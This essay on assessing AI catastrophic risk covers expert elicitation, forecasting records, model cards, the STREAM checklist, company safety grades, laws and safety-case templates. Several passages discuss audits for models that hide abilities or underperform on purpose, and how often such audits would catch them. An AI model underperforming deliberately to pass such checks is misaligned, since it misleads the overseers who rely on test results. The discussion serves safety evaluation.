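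For catastrophic risk, there are no past outcomes from which to build a formula or train an expert's judgment. Long experience with AI models gives a specialist useful knowledge of how they work, and perhaps good intuitions about how they fail in everyday use, but it can't have provided practice at predicting catastrophes. Reviewers still have to rely on expert judgment because no tested rule exists. They therefore have good reason to get separate estimates from several experts and to check how well each expert does on questions whose answers can be checked.

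## How can expert judgments be collected and tested?

Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for obtaining and combining experts' estimates, usually as probabilities. Organisations use it when a decision depends on something they can't measure directly, such as the chance of a serious accident at a nuclear plant. According to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years for one assessment of five American plants.

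### The steps

A much smaller example is *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study from the non-profit SaferAI on how much an AI model would help criminals create malware.

The researchers first needed a question with a definite answer. They described a criminal group attacking a large American company and told the experts that, without AI, the group had a 25% chance of creating working malware. The experts then estimated the chance if the group had an AI model, given the hardest challenge the model could solve on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. Some experts still found this too vague and asked how well the company was defended, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the challenge every time or only once.

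The experts spent seven and a half minutes on each of five puzzles, reading about it and writing down their own estimate with a short reason. Collecting estimates before discussion keeps the first or most senior speaker from pulling everyone towards one number. The experts then read each other's answers, talked for five minutes and gave a revised estimate. On the easiest puzzle, one expert went from 75% to 30%, close to everyone else's estimate. That expert may have misread the question, as two of the seven who finished the exercise did.

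Finally, the researchers left out those two and averaged the rest. The average chance of success rose from 25% to between 30% and 35% with the models of the time, and to between 40% and 65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles.

### Delphi and IDEA

The best-known procedure of this kind is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts send their estimates and reasons to a facilitator, who circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers over several rounds. Because the experts don't know who said what, they can't defer to a famous colleague and can change their minds without embarrassment. Three rounds typically take three or four months.

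In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts. On average, the panel gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took extra precautions. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something less tangible, such as the global collapse of democracy. Two experts who both answered 15% may therefore have been predicting very different events. Saeri and colleagues point this out, and describe the figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

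The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a modified Delphi method. Experts discuss their first estimates to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, not to reach a consensus. They then revise their estimates privately, and the organisers combine them mathematically. For each quantity, experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, their best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies between the two limits. These questions are meant to make them think about how they could be wrong before they settle on a range.

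Delphi and IDEA both have some support. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi panels usually beat both a simple average of one-off estimates and ordinary group discussion, but did not consistently beat other structured methods. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018), Hemming, Walshe and colleagues tested IDEA on questions about natural resources. They found that pooled estimates almost always beat those of individual experts, and that discussion improved the pooled estimates further.

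Neither procedure requires anyone to check whether the experts are good at estimating, even though a panel that agrees closely after three rounds can still be wrong.

### Scoring the experts

In Roger Cooke's classical model, experts answer the questions the organisers care about, along with calibration questions that test their judgment. The calibration questions come from the same field, and only the organisers know the answers.

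For each question, the expert gives three numbers: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one it has a 50% chance of falling below, and one it has a 95% chance of falling below. These divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true answers should fall in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. With *p* for these expected shares and *s* for the actual ones, the mismatch is:

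*I* = Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

*I* is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. For *N* questions, the calibration score is the chance that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2*NI*. This is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by bad luck.

Suppose an expert answers 20 questions, and the true answers fall in the four intervals 4, 6, 6 and 4 times. The shares are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, so:

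*I* = 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05) + 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.45) ≈ 0.31

2*NI* ≈ 12.4, which gives a score of about 0.006

This expert is overconfident, because 8 of the 20 answers fell outside the 5% to 95% range when only 2 should have. The table shows how the score changes with other results.

| True answers in each interval | Outside the range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 4 | 0.62 |
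| 3, 7, 7, 3 | 6 | 0.10 |
| 4, 6, 6, 4 | 8 | 0.006 |
| 0, 0, 18, 2 | 2 | 0.000004 |

The expert in the last row gave ranges of about the right width, but the true value was above the middle estimate every time. The score therefore detects consistent bias as well as overconfidence. It penalizes smaller faults only lightly, because an expert who misses twice as often as expected on 20 questions might just be unlucky.

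An expert can be well calibrated but give ranges too wide to be useful, so the Classical Model also has an information score, which rewards narrow ranges. Hanea and Nane explain in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* that the two scores together determine how much weight each expert's estimates get. Calibration matters more, so an expert can't make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges.

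### Should the best scorers count for more?

In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke analysed 33 studies that professionals carried out using the classical model between 2006 and March 2015. They report in a separate article that fewer than a third of the individual experts in these studies were statistically accurate. This is a strong reason to test experts, regardless of how the scores are then used.

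It is less clear that the scores should decide how much each expert's estimates count. Panels weighted by performance beat equally weighted ones in 32 of the 33 studies, but the researchers used the same calibration questions to set the weights and to judge the result, which favours the weighted panels.

Ideally, researchers would test a panel against the answers to the questions it was asked about, but these rarely become available. Instead, they set the weights with some of the calibration questions and judge the panel on the rest. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) discusses several such attempts by other researchers. Robert Clemen questioned in 2008 whether performance weights kept their advantage under this kind of test, but he had too few studies to settle the matter. In Colson and Cooke's larger set, performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33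 studies on a measure that combines calibration and information. Their advantage came from narrower ranges, but their calibration was somewhat worse than that of equal weights.

So the choice depends partly on what the estimates are for. Someone who mainly fears failing to anticipate an extreme result may prefer equal weights and wider ranges. Equal weights also did well in Dawes's formulas. An AI company could reasonably test its experts, publish their scores and still weight their judgments equally.

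### How have experts done on AI?

The outcomes of some forecasts about AI are now known. In the table, superforecasters are people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. A time horizon is the length of software task that a model completes at a given success rate, with length measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

| What people forecast | Typical forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
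| When AI would match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | After 2030 | By April 2025 |
| Share of novices who would complete three laboratory tasks with AI's help | 27% | 5.2% |
| Share who would complete them with only the internet | 12% | 6.6% |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May |
| Change in developers' working time when they could use AI in early 2025 | 24% less | 19% more |

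The virology forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match the virologists. OpenAI's o3 already could, though most participants had not expected this until the 2030s.

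An expert who learns that a model passed the test so early might not put the risk at 1.5%. The expert might decide that the test was easier than it looked, or that it has less to do with real laboratory work. The institute would have to ask the panel again to find out.

A later trial by the non-profit Active Site tested laboratory work, giving 153 novices eight weeks to try three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. About half could use AI models from the summer of 2025, and the others had only the internet. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict the results, and *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most overestimated how much the models would help. The reported percentages work out to about four successes with AI and five without, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit. But the median forecast, which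 implied about 20 successes with AI, was clearly too high.

The virologists did worst, with a median forecast of 40% for the group with AI, compared with 16% for the superforecasters. Perhaps they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But there were only 17 virologists, so the difference could be due to chance. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that in an earlier tournament with 169 participants, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. Both groups beat educated members of the public but underestimated AI progress.

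The time-horizon forecast suggests that people still underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that was still open when METR measured the time horizon of Anthropic's Mythos model. That one result accounted for most of the growth the experts expected by the end of the year, with more than seven months left.

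Experts tended to underestimate how quickly models' test scores would rise, and to assume too readily that models with high scores would help a beginner in the lab. A reviewer therefore can't correct a panel's estimates by adjusting every answer in the same direction.

Good forecasts on questions like these do not settle the larger question either. Before the trial's results came out, the middle half of estimates from Parry and colleagues' forecasters put the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 between 0.005% and 1%, a 200-fold range. The median was 0.3% for the whole group and 0.18% for the 15 people who predicted the trial best. Using only those 15 people's forecasts would have lowered the median a little, but nobody can yet check whether that would have made it more accurate.

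### Developers who misjudged their own speed

People can also be wrong about AI's effect on work they have just done. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial in which 16 programmers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task.

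The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards they thought AI had cut their time by 20%, but tasks with AI actually took 19% longer. Outside experts' predictions were less accurate, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning specialists 38%.

A developer who uses AI on a task never finds out how long the same task would have taken without it. Daily experience therefore doesn't provide the clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skilled intuition. The developers knew their projects well, but they had never been able to check how AI affected the time their tasks took.

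The slowdown finding is out of date, and Becker and colleagues warned at the time against applying it to other settings or later models. METR (2026) reported in February on a second trial that began in August 2025. AI cut working time by an estimated 18% among ten developers from the original trial and by 4% among 47 new ones. Both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect.

METR thinks the true saving was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided any task that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helped most.

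That leaves self-reports, which also have problems. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. Seven people gave at least two estimates of tenfold or more. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. AI companies use staff surveys like this in their risk reports, so the wording of the questions matters.

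### From test scores to estimates of harm

Safety reviewers usually want to know what a test score means for people outside the laboratory. SaferAI's malware pilot was an early attempt to find out, and its most useful result was a disagreement.

The experts worked in two groups, which ended up with different estimates. One group reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skill, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. The other thought the puzzles were tidy, isolated problems, while real malware involves many connected ones. Both groups had the same test results but interpreted them differently, so adding more puzzles to the test wouldn't have resolved the disagreement. If the organisers had run only one group, its members' agreement would have made the answer look more certain than it was.

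SaferAI's larger project covers nine kinds of cyberattack. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate the expected yearly loss from each by multiplying four quantities:

expected loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In a formula like this, modest disagreements about each quantity produce large differences in the predicted loss. An expert who thinks AI raises each quantity by half will predict about five times the loss, while one who thinks it doubles each will predict 16 times.

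Nine human experts estimated the quantities for one of the attacks, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. Each expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI ability, which meant up to 50 estimates per round, with ranges and reasons. Their estimates varied much more for open-ended quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. One expert seems to have overlooked the starting value and gave a figure a third as large. Another gave the same answer at every level of ability. The researchers could find these oddities because the procedure recorded each step separately, whereas a single overall opinion would have hidden them.

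For the other attacks, the researchers used AI models to simulate experts, and one human specialist checked the results. On the ransomware case, the models' probabilities were close to the human ones, but their estimates of the total increase in risk were sometimes less than a tenth of the human estimates. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions for now, which seems right.

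Lorenz and Fritz had more success with questions whose answers they could check. They asked panels of AI models to predict how well other models had scored on hacking tests, and the two leading models they tried were off by an average of about five percentage points. But the panels' stated ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test. Cheap estimates would let a company repeat an elicitation whenever it released a model, but predicting test scores well doesn't establish that the panels can predict harm.

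Cyber panels have decades of reports on real attacks to draw on. People estimating biological risk have to reason mostly about attacks that have never happened, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out, so they have much less evidence that could correct a mistaken assumption they share.

### What would a panel add to the audit for hidden abilities?

Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.1 came back clean, but the company didn't say how often the audit would catch a model that was hiding abilities. A company could ask a panel of experts to estimate that rate, which affects how much a clean result should reassure a reviewer. Suppose a reviewer initially sees a 20% chance that the model is hiding abilities, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit would catch 90% of such models, a clean result lowers the chance to about 2%. If it would catch only 20%, a clean result lowers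 the chance only to about 17%.

If one expert said 90% and another 20%, the company would learn that its evidence was weaker than the clean result suggested. It would learn less from their average, 55%. The experts' reasons might show that one was picturing a model that discusses its plan in the transcript, and the other a model that doesn't. The company could then ask both experts about each case separately.

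More rounds might bring the panel's estimates closer together, but the estimates would still be guesses if no one on the panel had seen the audit tried on an underperforming model. The company would learn more by trying the audit on models trained to underperform. Parry and colleagues' forecasters agreed much more closely about the risk of an outbreak after seeing both the trial's results and each other's forecasts.

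## What do model cards and scoring rubrics show, and what do they miss?

Outside experts get much of their information about an AI model from the developer's model card. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019, when people compared models mainly by their average score on a test. An average can hide poor results for some groups of people, so two of the card's nine sections cover the conditions that affect performance and the results under each one. The other seven cover the model's basic details, intended uses, performance measures, test data, training data, ethical considerations and remaining caveats.

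Mitchell and colleagues filled in two sample cards, for a model that detected smiles and one that detected toxic comments. A general-purpose model, by contrast, does thousands of jobs, and its score on each can change with the wording of the prompt. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) points out that the 2019 template doesn't require developers to link each ability to a particular test, prompt and scoring method, and has no separate section for safety tests. The largest developers now write much more than the template requires, as Anthropic did in its system card for Mythos 5.1.

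Less prominent models may come with very little safety information. When Dhar and colleagues filled in their own form for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model, they had to write "N.A." under both safety tests and outside risk assessments. A fixed form helps here because readers notice an empty row more easily than a subject missing from a long document.

### What 132 model documents left out

Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, checked how closely developers followed the 2019 proposal. They collected 102 model cards from companies, the code-sharing site GitHub and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. For comparison, they added 30 GitHub documents that did not mention model cards. They asked 22 yes-or-no questions about each document.

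Of the 22 kinds of information, 18 appeared in fewer than half of the documents. Only 32% described unsuitable uses of the model, and only 35% discussed ethics or bias. Fewer than 10% explained how the developers had dealt with an ethical problem or gave measurements of one.

Calling a document a model card didn't make much difference to how complete it was. Hugging Face calls every model's description page a model card and offers training in how to write one, but its cards contained about as much of the recommended information as the GitHub documents that never used the term. Cards from companies, and from GitHub developers who had chosen the format themselves, were more complete.

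The answers also varied a lot in quality. One card's answer about what inputs the model was built for included little more than the fact that it was a Dutch language model. Nvidia's card for a model that finds people and bags in images gave the exact image size and included a warning that the model may fail in dark lighting or when more than 20% of an object is hidden. A yes-or-no question can't distinguish between these two answers.

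Bhat and colleagues first tried to judge how well each document covered a topic, but the raters disagreed too much. They switched to asking whether the information was there. Raters could answer that more consistently, but the answers were less informative.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Two readers will sometimes give the same answer by luck, so researchers usually correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

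*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the readers agreed, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says yes. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two readers check 100 model cards for a discussion of ethics:

| | Second reader says yes | Second reader says no |
|---|---|---|
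| First reader says yes | 30 | 10 |
| First reader says no | 20 | 40 |

The two readers agree on 70 of the 100 cards, so *p*ₒ is 0.7. The first reader says yes 40% of the time and the second 50%. By chance, both would say yes on 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the cards and both would say no on 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%, so *p*ₑ is 0.5. Kappa is therefore (0.7 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.4, which is much weaker agreement than the 70% figure suggests.

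Correcting for chance agreement matters most for information that model cards rarely contain. Suppose two readers each find an item in 10 of 100 cards, but only two of those cards are the same. They still agree on 84 cards, because both say the item is missing from 82, but kappa is only about 0.11 because they rarely agree on which cards contain it.

Bhat and colleagues' second round of testing, on 15 documents, produced a kappa of 0.59. They then clarified the three questions that had caused the most disagreement, which concerned the model's intended inputs and its training data. When they tested those three on another 15 documents, kappa was 0.73. If chance agreement were 50%, these figures would mean that the readers gave the same answer about 80% and 87% of the time.

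The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers the whole rubric and the second covers only three questions. Those three probably started below 0.59, so clearer wording may have improved agreement on them by more than the difference between the two figures. But nobody measured whether agreement on the other 19 changed. Even a kappa of 1 would mean only that readers agreed about what a document said, not that the document was accurate.

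### Do prompts make the writer think?

Bhat and colleagues also built a tool to help people write better cards. It shows the recommended headings beside the programmer's code, explains what belongs under each one, links to good examples and warns the writer if a section is still empty when they export the card.

Sixteen people who had shared models before took part in a test of the tool. All of them had been told about the 2019 proposal, but only half had the tool. Each person received an incomplete card with three planted errors, such as a wrong description of the data, and had to improve it while working on a model.

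Three of the eight people with the tool added something about ethics, such as the model's use of data on race, and none of the eight without it did. This is weak evidence, because the groups were small and one of those three couldn't use the tool until the end of the session because of a technical fault. The tool made no visible difference to accuracy. The people who had it fixed 9 of their 24 planted errors, and the others fixed 10.

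The prompts may have worked like the surgical checklist's reminder about antibiotics, by drawing attention to a step that people tend to skip. But a prompt to fill in an empty section gives the writer no particular reason to reread sections that are already filled in.

### STREAM: a checklist for reports on dangerous abilities

The standard most relevant to frontier models is STREAM. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues developed it after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies (*STREAM (ChemBio)*, 2025). Its 28 criteria, in six groups, cover one kind of evidence, models' scores on sets of questions about the chemistry and biology that could help someone make a weapon.

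| Group | Criteria | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | 3 | Which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out? |
| Test design and grading | 9 | How many questions did the test have? |
| Elicitation | 3 | Exactly which version of the model took the test? |
| Performance | 3 | How uncertain is the score, and how many times did the developer run the test? |
| Comparison | 5 | How well did human experts do? |
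| Interpretation | 5 | What evidence would have changed the conclusion? |

No more than 23 criteria apply to any single test because some are alternatives, such as those for human graders and those for automatic graders. The developer can leave out details that would help an attacker, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body.

McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM assesses how well a test is reported, not how good the test is. A developer could describe a useless test perfectly and get full marks. But the description would let an expert see that the test was useless, so a reporting checklist is worth having even when it can't show by itself whether a test is sound.

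Some of STREAM's questions would also help with Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.1 for hidden abilities, although STREAM doesn't cover that kind of test. One is whether anyone compared an automatic grader's verdicts with those of people or other graders. This matters a great deal because a model rated all 800 transcripts in the audit. None of the 28 questions covers how often a test would catch a model that was underperforming on purpose.

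### Three reports against the standard

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out in spring 2025, before STREAM existed, and were among the most detailed at the time.

Sixteen of the 23 criteria were partly met by at least one report, but no single report came close to meeting 16 on any one test. Anthropic's report met 11 of 23, at least in part, on its best-documented test, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. OpenAI's met 11 of 20 on a test about laboratory procedures but only 8 of 22 on a test with long answers about biological risk. The totals differ because some criteria don't apply to some tests.

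All three reports missed the other seven criteria. For instance, none gave an example question. Anthropic had used a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons, and without an example, readers couldn't tell whether it tested recall of facts or the ability to plan. None of the reports fully described how the testers had tried to get the model's best performance either.

None of the reports clearly stated what evidence would have led the company to a different conclusion. In late 2026, Mowshowitz was still making that complaint about Anthropic's decision on biological risk. Reed and colleagues accept that companies may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole instead of binding themselves to a number. They suggest that companies at least publish in advance which results would make them more worried, while remaining free to revise their interpretation later.

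For most tests, two analysts separately scored the reports against every criterion, noting the passages that supported each answer and writing a short reason for it. All three authors then met to settle disagreements, usually by consensus and in a few cases by majority vote. They sent the results to the companies and considered any objections before finalising them. Because time was short, only one analyst did the first scoring of the Gemini report, although all three authors discussed it afterwards.

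Even so, they write that deciding whether a report met a criterion "unavoidably required some subjective judgement". All three had helped to write STREAM and had a detailed guide to what counted as partial and full credit. If STREAM's own writers needed a meeting to apply it, a clerk working alone would probably produce less reliable scores. A clerk could still handle the simplest criteria, such as whether the report gives the number of questions.

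### How a completed item can mislead

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio, measures whether a model can find what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI said in its report that it used a multiple-choice version with one correct answer per question. The older o1 and o3 both scored 59% on it, so a reader could reasonably have concluded that o3 was no better at virology.

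SecureBio later gave both models a harder version, in which they had to pick out every correct answer. o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Both models may have already reached the ceiling of the easier version, which would have hidden the difference between them.

OpenAI had disclosed the format accurately, so a reviewer could have ticked that item. SecureBio published its recommended method only after the report came out, so OpenAI couldn't have followed it. A reader had to know that a test can become too easy to distinguish between two models, and suspect that this one had, to see the problem. OpenAI did explain a similar choice for another test in the same report, so STREAM's request that developers describe any changes to a test's usual method seems reasonable.

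Filling in a missing item can also introduce a new problem. Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts. The model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. But they note that the experts took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did. The comparison is still better than none, because readers of the original chart couldn't tell whether any of the scores were worrying. But a row headed "human experts" would look complete to anyone who didn't check which version the experts took.

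### Finding the gaps automatically

Software can look for missing details in far more reports than people can read. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that combines results from leaderboards, developers and independent testers. The system covers 5,816 models, 635 tests and about 102,000 results.

Researchers can't repeat a test without knowing settings such as how much randomness the model used in choosing words and how long its answers could be. At least one such basic detail was missing for 96.5% of the scores. The system had results from both the developer and an outsider for 180 pairings of a model with a test. The outsiders' records included 16.6% of these details on average, and the developers' records included none. The tests were also poorly documented, and the median test had 10.7% of the recommended information.

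Missing settings matter because scores often differ between testers. Reuel and colleagues could compare several organisations' results on the same measure in 181 cases, and in 94 of them the results differed by more than their 5% threshold. Some of those differences may be chance, since the threshold doesn't allow for random variation. For 98% of model-test pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers had nothing to compare it with.

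These figures describe AI testing in general, not safety tests in particular, and a detail counts as missing if it never reached the database. Still, a fixed list can completely take over one part of a review, which is looking for blank fields. Reuel and colleagues report the gaps without turning them into a grade. A reader can see, for example, that nobody has documented how the tester prompted the model, and decide whether that matters.

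### Grading whole companies

Other rubrics grade the company instead of a single report. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposed grading companies' safety policies from A to F on seven criteria, backed by 21 more specific indicators. Assessors judge the quality of a policy. To grade its credibility, for example, they consider whether there is a clear path from its rules to lower risk, whether evidence supports that path and whether relevant experts find it believable.

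An assessor can't answer such questions without expertise. The proposal warns that many criteria are hard to measure objectively, that assessors may struggle to tell the six grades apart, and that the need for judgment limits who could credibly use the rubric. It suggests surveying outside researchers, running a Delphi study, or hiring auditors who can see confidential information, all of which use the rubric to organise experts' work rather than to replace the experts.

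SaferAI, the non-profit behind the malware study, instead scored 12 companies' policies on 65 criteria with fixed weights in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, the median was 18% and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A company that copied the best existing policy on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores don't just reflect an impossible standard.

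One researcher scored most of the criteria, a second scored those on governance, and two more reviewed the results. They published a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores, so a company or a critic can dispute any score. SaferAI also helped to write the policy of G42, which came third.

Stelling and colleagues could score this way partly because they assessed whether a company had made a commitment, not whether it was a good one. A company could get a high mark for setting capability thresholds even if they were too high to catch anything dangerous, or for promising an outside audit even if it hired an incompetent auditor. A high mark also doesn't show that a company kept its commitments. For example, xAI's policy committed it to sharing test results, but it released its Grok 4 model without a model card.

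The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) leaves much more to its graders' judgment. Its summer edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, including test results, whistleblowing policies and plans for controlling very powerful AI. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew about. They could weight the indicators however they liked. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the area grades.

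On a scale where an A is 4.0, Anthropic got 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The letter grades are less precise than they look, since OpenAI's 2.28 appears as a C in the index's table and a C+ in its text. The overall scores also hide large differences between categories. Anthropic's combines a B+ for sharing information with a D+ for its preparations against existential risk, and the D+ matters much more to a reader worried about losing control of AI.

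Some indicators measure cooperation or policy positions more than safety. One is whether the company answered the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire, and another is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. The institute also acknowledges that it often can't tell a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little about its practices. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly warns that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model behaves.

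### How far do the graders agree?

Neither of these scorings comes with a kappa. SaferAI's reviewers discussed the scores until they mostly agreed, so they never produced separate sets to compare. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, but its summary shows some disagreement. On whistleblowing, some reviewers thought there was little to assess at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted in the companies' favour that nobody had reported any retaliation there.

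*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used an automated system to score the documentation of 50 models for less than $3 in total.

| Scoring | What it scores | Who scores | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues | Commitments in safety policies | Four researchers | 34% | 16% |
| Future of Life Institute | Practices, policies and disclosures | Seven outside experts | 2.66 (C+) | 0.65 (F) |
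| Mamirov and colleagues | Model documentation | Software | 80% | 80% |

So xAI ties with Anthropic in one scoring and fails in another. Some of this may be error, but the scorings also cover different things at different times. A company can fill in most of the expected headings in its model documentation and still have a weak policy and no visible safety team. The results for Meta and Google DeepMind also differ between scorings, though by less. SaferAI put Meta one percentage point ahead because its policy made firmer commitments, while the experts on the index, who looked at a wider range of evidence, put Google DeepMind well ahead.

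The SaferAI researchers and the index's experts agree more about specific weaknesses than about rankings. Both found that companies rarely define their danger thresholds in measurable terms, and that few give anyone independent the power to check or stop a decision. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because only the grading was separate. The index took its indicators for safety policies from SaferAI and drew on evidence that SaferAI had collected.

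An outsider can trace every point in SaferAI's scoring but learns little from it about whether a commitment would work. The index's experts can consider quality, but nobody outside the panel can reconstruct how seven people turned hundreds of pieces of evidence into a C+. The institute could make the grades easier to trace by publishing each expert's grades without names.

### What the law requires

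Lawmakers have begun to require some of these documents. Among other rules, the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to test their models and try to make them fail. According to Stelling and colleagues, a developer can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice, and must then give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets specified criteria for managing risk.

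California's law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they manage risk, including risks from models they use only internally. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 were also in force or due to take effect by the summer of 2026. The Future of Life Institute gives its experts the relevant parts of these laws as background, but tells them not to use the requirements as a grading scheme.

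A clerk can confirm that a company has published a framework and that it covers internal use. EU officials need more expertise than that to decide whether a framework meets the EU's criteria, as they would to decide whether its safeguards are strong enough. New York City's hiring law ran into trouble because employers decided for themselves whether it covered them. California's law instead lets companies write the promises that the state can fine them for breaking.

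That gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the promises vague. A company that writes "we will pause development if the model passes this test" clearly breaks its word if it then doesn't pause, but it can hardly break a promise that it "may consider" pausing. Most of the frameworks in SaferAI's study used this vaguer wording for important steps such as pausing. SaferAI gave such wording lower scores, which gives companies a reason to make firmer promises, but only if they care more about the score than about the fine.

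## How much of a safety case can a template supply?

A company can keep every promise in its safety framework and still release a dangerous model if the promises were too weak. A safety case is meant to deal with that problem. Buhl and colleagues point out that the developer must show that it followed its framework and also explain why following it keeps the risk acceptable. Few people have written such arguments about AI, so researchers have published templates that supply part of the work in advance.

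### The parts of a safety case

Many of these templates use a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). The table shows its parts with a simplified example from *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), which GovAI and the British government's AI Security Institute wrote. The example concerns whether a model could help an amateur find security flaws in the computers behind essential services, such as the power grid.

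| Part | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | States something true or false | The model can't make an amateur as good at finding these flaws as a trained beginner |
| Argument | Links the claim to something easier to check | A model that does badly on a set of security puzzles would be little help with the real systems |
| Side-claim | States what the argument depends on | The puzzles resemble the real task |
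| Sub-claim | Is specific enough to test | The model scored no higher than a trained beginner on the puzzles |
| Evidence | Supports the sub-claim | The scores and a record of each attempt |
| Defeater | Gives a reason the case could be wrong | The model may have failed on purpose |

This argument uses substitution, replacing a claim about real systems with one about puzzles. Other arguments use decomposition, in which the developer splits a broad claim into parts, such as one for each kind of attack, and adds a side-claim that the parts cover everything. In both cases, a reviewer can accept all the evidence and still reject the conclusion. For example, a reviewer might agree that a puzzle score is accurate but doubt that the puzzles are similar enough to a power grid for the score to be evidence about it.

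The full template puts the check for deliberate underperformance directly beneath the score that depends on it. That layout would have made it easy to see that Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.1 hadn't sampled the tests behind its conclusion about novel weapons.

### What do the templates leave blank?

Goemans and colleagues specify the steps that link the overall goal to the test results, but leave most of the judgments within those steps to the developer.

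| Step | What the template fixes | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
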